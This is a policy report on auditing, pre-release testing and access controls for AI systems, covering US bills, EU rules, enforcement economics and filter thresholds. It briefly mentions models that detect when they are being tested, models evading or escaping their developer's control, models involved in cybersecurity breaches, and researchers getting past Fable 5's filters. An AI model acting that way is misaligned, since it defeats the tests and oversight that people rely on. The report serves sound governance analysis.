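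Two federal proposals go further. The first is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a federal licence. The IVO would audit them every six months and whenever the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Department of Commerce, requested an audit. These duties would expire after three years, so each developer would have at most about six regular audits.

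Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the schedule by the size of the developer, measured over the previous three years:

- A **large** developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An outside auditor would check every year whether it follows its own safety framework.
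- A **very large** developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would need the yearly audit and also an IVO that continually assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would choose how often to report, but at least every six months.

The bill would add two kinds of extra review for very large developers. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could order an assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident or a substantial modification. An IVO would also have to report within seven days if it concluded that its last favourable finding no longer held because of new abilities or changes to a model. The developer would then have seven days to tell the IVO how it will respond.

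Congress has passed neither proposal. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

In the EU, some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act limits these certificates to four years for Annex III uses and five for AI in regulated products, and renewal requires a re-assessment. Before a certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the developer doesn't fix the problem in time.

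For the most advanced general-purpose models, developers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must assess their own safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They also write a report on each model. The online edition of the code, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists events that require an update to this report:

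- The model's abilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People start to use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods, or other developments, cast doubt on the earlier assessment.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as similarly safe to a reference model or safer, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

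The interval formula gives the expected harm (r × h) at which each audit schedule is best. If perfect audits cost $500,000 each, a yearly audit is best when expected harm is $1 million a year, a six-monthly audit when it is $4 million, and a four-yearly audit when it is only $62,500. The frontier developer in the example had an expected harm of $10 million a year, so a yearly audit would be best only if each one cost $5 million, including the developer's staff time. A thorough audit of a large company could cost that much, but $5 million is well above the AI Assurance Levels proposal's estimates for all but the most demanding audits.

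The time it takes to correct a violation also matters. In the example, every 30 days between finding a violation and ending it adds about $800,000 a year in expected harm, more than the price of an audit. Changing T does not reduce this harm. The FRONTIER Act's short deadlines for a developer's response could therefore be worth as much as extra audits.

### Schedules against the pace of releases

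Developers release new models more often than any of these schedules require audits. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If each model is a company's newest for three months, an auditor who tests only the newest model will examine one model in four with yearly audits, or half of them with audits every six months.

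This problem affects the Illinois audit less than it seems to, because the audit covers the developer's conduct over time. The auditor can check the records to see whether the developer ran the required tests on all four models. But if the developer skipped the tests for a model released just after the last audit, that model may have been in use for nearly a year, and the developer may have released three newer ones, before anyone outside the company finds out.

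AI systems also change more often than their version numbers do. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without announcing a new model, and the bank using the loan system can move its cut-off in an afternoon. For these changes, audit triggers matter more than scheduled audits, but it is hard to decide which changes should trigger an audit.

Under the EU code, the developer both makes that decision and carries out the assessment. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days, which would give developers less discretion. But developers would still be the first to apply the criteria to their own changes. A developer could describe a major change as minor, or split it into smaller steps that each fall below the threshold.

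Das and colleagues' work on strategic reports suggests aiming audits at the changes that developers report as minor. If a developer makes 40 such changes a year and an auditor examines ten at random, a mislabelled change has a 25% chance of being selected. The auditor should also compare the model with its state at the last full assessment, to expose a large change made in small steps.

### More audits for companies with a bad record

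A regulator with many companies to watch can also use past results to decide on the next audit. The best-known theory of this practice comes from Winston Harrington's 1988 work on a puzzle in US environmental policy. *Regulatory dealing* describes the puzzle: firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

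Harrington's explanation was that firms care about what happens after an audit. In his model, a regulator puts firms into two groups. It rarely audits the first group and treats violators leniently, but moves those it catches into the second group, which faces frequent audits and heavier fines. Firms leave the second group by passing audits.

Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year, the law caps fines at $3 million, and audits are always accurate. If the regulator treated all companies alike, it would have to audit two-thirds of them each year. Instead, it audits 10% of the first group, where violators receive only a warning, and 50% of the second group. A company in the second group that passes an audit has a one-in-five chance of moving to the first group.

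The expected fine in the second group is $1.5 million a year, so a company there still gains $0.5 million by violating. But a company that complies has a 10% chance of release each year. If companies value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, release is worth about $7.1 million to them, and a 10% chance of it next year is worth $0.64 million, so they comply. In the long run, half of the companies are in the second group and comply, and the average audit rate is 30%. If every company were audited at that rate, none would comply.

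However, release is valuable only because companies in the first group can break the rule cheaply, and in this example all of them do. That may be tolerable for minor pollution when fines are too low to achieve anything better, but not for skipped tests on dangerous models.

The evidence for the model is mixed too. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attributed to imperfect calculations by participants. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation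 for the same puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

For AI, a regulator could base audit rates on a company's record without creating a lax first group. It would audit every company at least as often as Becker's condition requires, such as at a rate of 20% a year for the developer with a $20 million fine. After a violation, it would audit the company every year until the company had passed several audits. Companies with good records would be audited less often, but still often enough to deter violations. If a company has no record yet, the regulator can set the rate by risk instead. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, auditors check whether a model's risk profile determines how often and how deeply the company audits it.

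### Two field experiments

Two large experiments tested what happens when real authorities audit more. Neither involved AI.

Benjamin Olken's 2007 study covered about 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for a random set of villages to learn before construction began that they would certainly be audited. To measure theft separately from the audits, his team had engineers dig samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what each village claimed to have spent. In villages with the usual audit risk, about 28% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit cut this by about eight percentage points.

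A 25-fold increase in the audit rate reduced theft by less than a third. An audit was now certain, but it might not prove the theft or lead to punishment. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a form of favouritism that is harder to fault from the paperwork.

Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2018 on an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random half of the plants, and the researchers had it assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the targets. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator reserved its harsh penalties for extreme violators, and it found fewer of them through the random visits than through the inspections it targeted itself.

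When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimated that these plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. They also estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This last estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a small effect.

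Olken's result applies most directly to laws that make audits certain, as Illinois's will. It suggests that a yearly audit will improve conduct, but that many violations will remain unless auditors can prove them and the Attorney General acts on the findings. Companies may also switch to violations that the audit doesn't cover. A developer could run every test its framework requires but make the tests easier. Olken could see how much theft remained because his engineers measured it independently. A regulator that wants to know how many AI violations remain will also need an independent measure, such as planted violations.

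The Gujarat result depends on how well the regulator knows the companies. Inspectors there had years of experience with local plants, while an AI regulator in its first years will have few past audits to help it judge who is likely to break the rules. Frontier developers are also so few that a regulator can audit all of them and only has to choose which models and changes to examine. Hiring tools and credit scores are closer to the Gujarat case, because thousands of companies use them and the worst offenders may do much of the harm. A regulator in that field could begin with mostly random audits and move towards targeted ones as it learns which warning signs predict violations, while keeping enough random audits to notice when those signs stop being predictive.

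## What must be shown before a system is released

A release gate comes earlier than any audit of a system in use, but some dangerous systems will pass its tests and some safe ones will fail. A stricter pass mark lets fewer dangerous systems through but also blocks more safe ones.

### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 candidate systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those and passes 95% of the safe ones. Ten dangerous systems and about 902 safe ones then pass, so about 1.1% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If the test catches only 40%, 30 dangerous systems get through and the share rises to 3.2%. Without a test it would be 5%. In symbols, if π is the share of candidates that are dangerous, s the sensitivity and φ the false-positive rate, the share of dangerous systems among those that pass is

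π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − φ)]

The better of these two tests also fails about 48 safe systems, more than the 40 dangerous ones it catches, so a developer whose system fails can correctly argue that it is probably safe. Whether the system should still be held back depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous system compares with the harm from holding back a safe one.

Most tests produce a score, and the operator of the gate decides which score is good enough. The table shows three possible pass marks for an invented test. For each one, it gives the average cost per candidate of both kinds of mistake, releasing an unsafe system and holding back a safe one, assuming that holding back a safe system costs $10 million in delay.

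| Pass mark | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems passed | Cost if a dangerous release does $20 million in harm | Cost at $100 million | Cost at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 56% | 99% | $0.5 million | $2.3 million | $22.1 million |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Strict | 95% | 80% | $2.0 million | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |

Each pass mark is the cheapest for one level of harm. The choice depends on the ratio of the cost of the harm to the cost of a delay, so if a delay cost $100 million, the middle mark would be best for a harm of $1 billion. Holding back every system would cost $9.5 million per candidate, which is less than the strict mark costs once the harm exceeds about $3 billion. Above that level, the operator should wait for a better test.

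The same reasoning gives a rule for a single system. If the test results leave a probability p that it is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of p × H, where H is the harm, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × D, where D is the cost of delay. The gate should hold the system back when

p > D / (D + H)

With a delay cost of $10 million, the limit is 33% for a harm of $20 million and about 1% for a harm of $1 billion.

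Nobody knows what share of candidate frontier models are dangerous. If it were 1%, the middle pass mark would be better than no gate only if the harm was at least six times the loss from delay. At 5%, the harm would have to be at least 1.2 times that loss.

Developers can also retake a test their system has failed. If a dangerous system has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The operator therefore needs to know about every attempt, including those the developer made in private.

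The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would write a similar weighing of costs into law. Licensed auditors would assess whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard sets no fixed limit on risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion could meet it despite a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, even if the people who would suffer the damage got few of the benefits.

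### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers of frontier models operate the main release gate themselves. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and chooses tests that should reveal it. It runs the tests during and after training. If the model may have crossed the threshold for that ability, the developer adds safeguards, and senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

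Anthropic treated such a threshold as met when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models met the threshold but could not do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model met it. It therefore added filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons and tightened the security of the model's weights, announcing these measures the day it released the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

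In these cases, the developers put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a system was safe, since doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. But crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release without preventing it, and each company judged its own evidence. A company under pressure to release a model may also be late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible of Anthropic's July models.

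State laws support this approach but don't set the standard a system must meet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in US states and abroad, on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill's successor, now the state's frontier AI law, as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

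### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's gate for high-risk systems, conformity assessment, will be binding once the high-risk duties apply. For most of the uses in Annex III, however, the developer assesses itself. The software company in the loan example would go through these steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements.
2. It compares the technical documentation of the loan system with the requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight.
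3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, on the system.

No outsider has to see the file before the sale. Authorities can ask for it afterwards, and the company must keep it for ten years.

| Type of system | Who makes the assessment |
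|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The developer |
| Biometric systems, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the users are police, immigration or asylum services |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Normally a notified body, under the law for that product |

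The missing technical standards therefore matter most for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Unless the standards bodies publish those standards in time, developers of these systems will have to use a notified body.

A notified body reviews the developer's quality management and documentation. It can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. It can access the trained model only if other methods weren't enough to check compliance. If it isn't satisfied, it refuses the certificate and the developer can't sell the system.

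The act is more specific about what developers must examine than about the results they must achieve. The software company must check its data for bias and state how accurate its system is, but the act sets no maximum gap in approval rates between groups. The company could complete every step properly and still sell a system that breaks the fairness rule in the loan example.

General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment, and even under the EU's code of practice no authority has to approve them before release.

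### Government tests before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a federal review of the most advanced models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the procedure. The National Security Agency oversees classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

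The review is voluntary for developers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. In late June the White House was still urging Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless sees the order as a significant step because it creates a permanent system for testing models before release.

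Outsiders can't tell how good the tests are. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Test questions should be kept secret because developers could train their models on them. But the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no one outside the government can catch its errors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, carry out the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision.

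The civilian testing centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in a weak position. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth the size of its British counterpart's, UK AISI. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact but did not explain how the government would monitor it.

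UK AISI also tests models before release, but only with the developer's agreement, which leaves it exposed to pressure from other governments. According to an October Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked US developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but has since dropped that request.

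Some US proposals would make testing compulsory. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards with "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. Her plan isn't yet a bill and doesn't settle how the standards would be enforced, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

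### Who has to prove what

Evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, so its release often depends on who has the burden of proof. In such cases, the model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe, but can be released if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
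| Developer's own threshold | The developer, to its own managers | The company decides |
| EU self-assessment | The developer must document compliance | The developer should not sell, but no outsider checks beforehand |
| EU notified body | The developer must satisfy the body | No certificate and no sale |
| US and UK voluntary tests | Nobody has to show anything | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The Commerce Secretary must make a finding and defend it at a hearing | A provisional order can stop the model for up to 45 days |
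| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department must persuade a court | The model stays available |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both contain emergency powers, which also apply to models already in use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. The process has several steps:

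1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer first gets a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
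3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the model stays suspended unless the court decides otherwise. The court can overturn the order only on narrow grounds, for example if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

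Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would instead require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and make its case before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to be imminent, reach the same scale of harm as in California's law, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Critics said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on overriding state laws.

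There is a reasonable case for involving a court first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can appoint the officer who hears the developer's objections, and courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaces it. A politically motivated Secretary could therefore stop a company's main product for 45 days, which is half as long as a new model typically remains its developer's newest. Judges can also act within days in an emergency.

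The rule for a single system shows, however, that a heavy burden of proof can set the threshold for suspension too high. If a judge required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, the threshold for p would be 50%, which is right only if the harm is no greater than the cost of suspension. For a harm of $1 billion and a suspension that costs $10 million, the threshold should be about 1%. The government's burden is somewhat lighter than this suggests, because it would have to prove only that a serious risk exists, and a 5% chance of catastrophe might qualify.

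The requirement that harm be imminent may be the greater obstacle under both proposals. Tests can show that a model could help with a biological weapon, but they can rarely show that someone is about to use it for that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, observes that the government would learn about many incidents that caused no harm but could act only on large events. Emergency powers are therefore a poor substitute for a release gate, and they help most when a danger becomes obvious after release.

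### Releasing in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, starting with its own staff, then adding a small group of vetted users, then paying customers and finally the public. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 by size, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

Each stage of a release tests the system again. Suppose a pilot with few users reveals half of the dangerous systems that passed the first gate. With the middle pass mark, the share of dangerous systems among those fully released falls from 1.1% to about 0.55%, and the pilot itself does less harm because fewer people are exposed. The pilot is less informative about deliberate misuse, because vetted users are the least likely to attempt it.

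The last stage for some models is publishing the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. A cautious developer would therefore set its strictest pass mark for this step. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

### Models in use before release

A gate at public release comes too late for some of the most serious risks. Developers use new models internally to write code and do research, sometimes for months before release and often with more permissions than any customer would get. During that time, thieves can steal the weights, and a model can evade control or speed up the development of its successor.

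Breaches in 2026 drew attention to this gap. CFO Dive reports that Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity breaches by some of its models shortly after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

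The bill covers internal use of models. Large developers would have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. They would also normally have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months. California already requires similar summaries. The licensed auditors of very large developers would also examine internal use, and an emergency order could stop it. However, the public report on each new model would be due only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a developer could use a model internally for a year without publishing a report.

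EU conformity assessment applies to a high-risk system that a company builds for its own use. A bank that developed its own loan system, for example, would have to assess it before using it on applicants. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and many of the risks of a frontier model first arise during that period.

A developer could close much of this gap with an earlier gate, by testing a model during training and again before staff can use it widely. These tests would have to be quick enough to repeat as the model improves.

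### Objections to gates

The most common objection is delay. The May 2026 draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a company releases a new model about every three months, a 90-day wait would last as long as the time between releases, and the final 30-day limit takes up to a third of it. Delay can also harm the public, for instance when a new model would have helped companies find and fix security flaws.

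Drug regulation offers some evidence of what happens when companies must prove their claims before release. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Later comparisons with Britain suggested that regulation caused only part of the decline. Officials may also require too much proof because the public blames them for approving dangerous products but seldom notices the benefits lost through delay.

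Government testers can avoid much of the delay by starting while the developer is still testing. A gate can also be limited to systems that could do great harm. For a hiring tool that a company can easily correct, a lenient gate and regular audits may be enough, while a model that could help cause a catastrophe justifies a long wait.

Gates can also favour large companies. A test that costs $1 million is trivial for a developer with $5 billion in revenue but takes a fifth of the revenue of one with $5 million. When a leading company such as OpenAI calls for compulsory testing, rivals may suspect that it wants to keep them out. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by exempting small developers from its heavier duties, but those duties would then not cover any dangerous models they build. Unclear rules can also give some companies an unfair advantage. The executive order sets no public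 criteria for "trusted partners", so a company that doesn't get early access to a new model can't tell why.

A weak test is the hardest problem to solve. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a test may miss most of the dangerous models. A test with 40% sensitivity still reduces the number of dangerous releases in the example from 50 to 30, but this benefit is easy to lose. If passing the test makes developers and users less careful, so that each dangerous release does two-thirds more harm, total harm will be as large as without the gate.

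## Limiting who may use a capability and which outputs pass

A release gate applies to a whole model, but most people use even a dangerous model for harmless work. Developers can therefore release a model and restrict only its dangerous abilities. Access tiers limit who may use those abilities, and filters screen individual requests and answers.

Toby Shevlane set out the basic idea in a 2022 paper on "structured access". The developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, instead of publishing it for anyone to download. The developer must restrict how people use the model and prevent them from removing the restrictions by altering or copying the model. OpenAI had offered its language model GPT-3 this way since 2020, at first only to approved applicants.

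Developers now use roughly four tiers:

| Tier | What a user must show | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with filters |
| Identity-checked | Who they are, and that their work is lawful | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
| Vetted for a purpose | An organisation's need for the ability, and its security | OpenAI's Daybreak Red; Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
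| Closed | No outsider qualifies | Models that a developer uses only internally |

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding it to attack, so the wording of a request often doesn't reveal the user's intention. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the user as well as the request. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated process met fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

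The programme grew in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users who gave further proof that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model that refuses fewer requests and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access and thought it inappropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

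OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each access level allowed as of May. The standard model refused to write a demonstration of a published software flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for testing a fix in the user's own environment but refused to run the attack on a live target, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. Filters at the trusted-access level still blocked credential theft, the spread of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

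In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue for general defensive work and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a differently trained model available through Red, completed 95.0% of advanced requests in an internal test. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. Blue removed the filters around Sol, but this made almost no difference to advanced requests because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse them.

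OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, and requires them to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Organisations need separate approval for Red and must pass stronger verification. Users of either tier may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal attestations.

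Access to the most capable models has been narrower than first promised. In September OpenAI concluded that its new general model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It therefore limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Blue customers can use Astra only with the standard safeguards.

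In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

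In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health systems. It chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). New partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

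A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user is told. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters.

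Anthropic also planned a programme to give a small number of vetted life-science researchers the model without its biology and chemistry filters, but with its cyber filters still on. The company had made the biology filter broad because the same skill can help develop both medicines and weapons. For example, its models did well at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and someone could use that ability to design a dangerous virus.

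On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When a developer can't check who meets an access rule, the rule may therefore shut out every user, including those it allows.

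Over the year, OpenAI restricted its most capable cyber model to fewer users while Anthropic gave more organisations access, and the two companies' access policies became similar. Each now sells a filtered model to the public and gives vetted organisations a less restricted one. Google does much the same through its Fairwind Program, according to Shao.

### When a filter should block a request

The rule for holding back a system also works for a single request, with V, the value lost when the filter blocks a legitimate request, in place of the cost of delay. If H is now the average harm from answering a harmful request, the filter should block any request whose probability p of being harmful is high enough that

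p > V / (V + H)

Suppose blocking a legitimate request costs the user $5, and answering a harmful one does $50,000 of harm on average, since most attempts to misuse an answer fail. The filter should then block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 5/50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. It should therefore block a request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, even though 999 of every 1,000 such requests are legitimate.

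Anthropic openly follows this logic by setting its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Passing flagged requests to an older model also makes a broad filter easier to justify. If the older model's answer is worth $4 to the user, blocking costs $1 instead of $5, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000. This works only if the older model can't do the same harm.

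Vetting users shifts the calculation the other way, toward allowing requests. Suppose an anonymous request has a 1-in-100 chance of being harmful, the same request from a vetted security researcher has a 1-in-10,000 chance, and a refusal costs the researcher $500 of working time. The threshold for the researcher is 500/50,500, or about 1%, and the request is well below it, so the filter should let it through. The low probability no longer applies if someone steals the account, which is why both companies emphasize account security so heavily. Verifying identity also makes misuse easier to punish, since a banned user can't simply register again under another name.

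### One harmful request in 100,000

Even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it flags a request, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

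The filter is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106, well above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Blocking every flagged request is worthwhile as long as giving a harmful answer is more than about 105 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request. But a flag is too weak as evidence to justify closing someone's account or reporting them to the police.

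A second, more expensive check can remove most of the false alarms. Under the table's assumptions, this check flags 95% of the harmful requests it sees and 2% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer then examines the requests it flagged and upholds the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Flagged after | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are correct |
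|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Human reviewer | 81 | 10 | 89% |

Each stage also lets some harmful requests through, so the system catches 81% of them instead of 95%. The gain in accuracy depends on the stages making different mistakes. If the second check tends to wrongly flag the same harmless requests as the first filter, far more than 200 will remain flagged.

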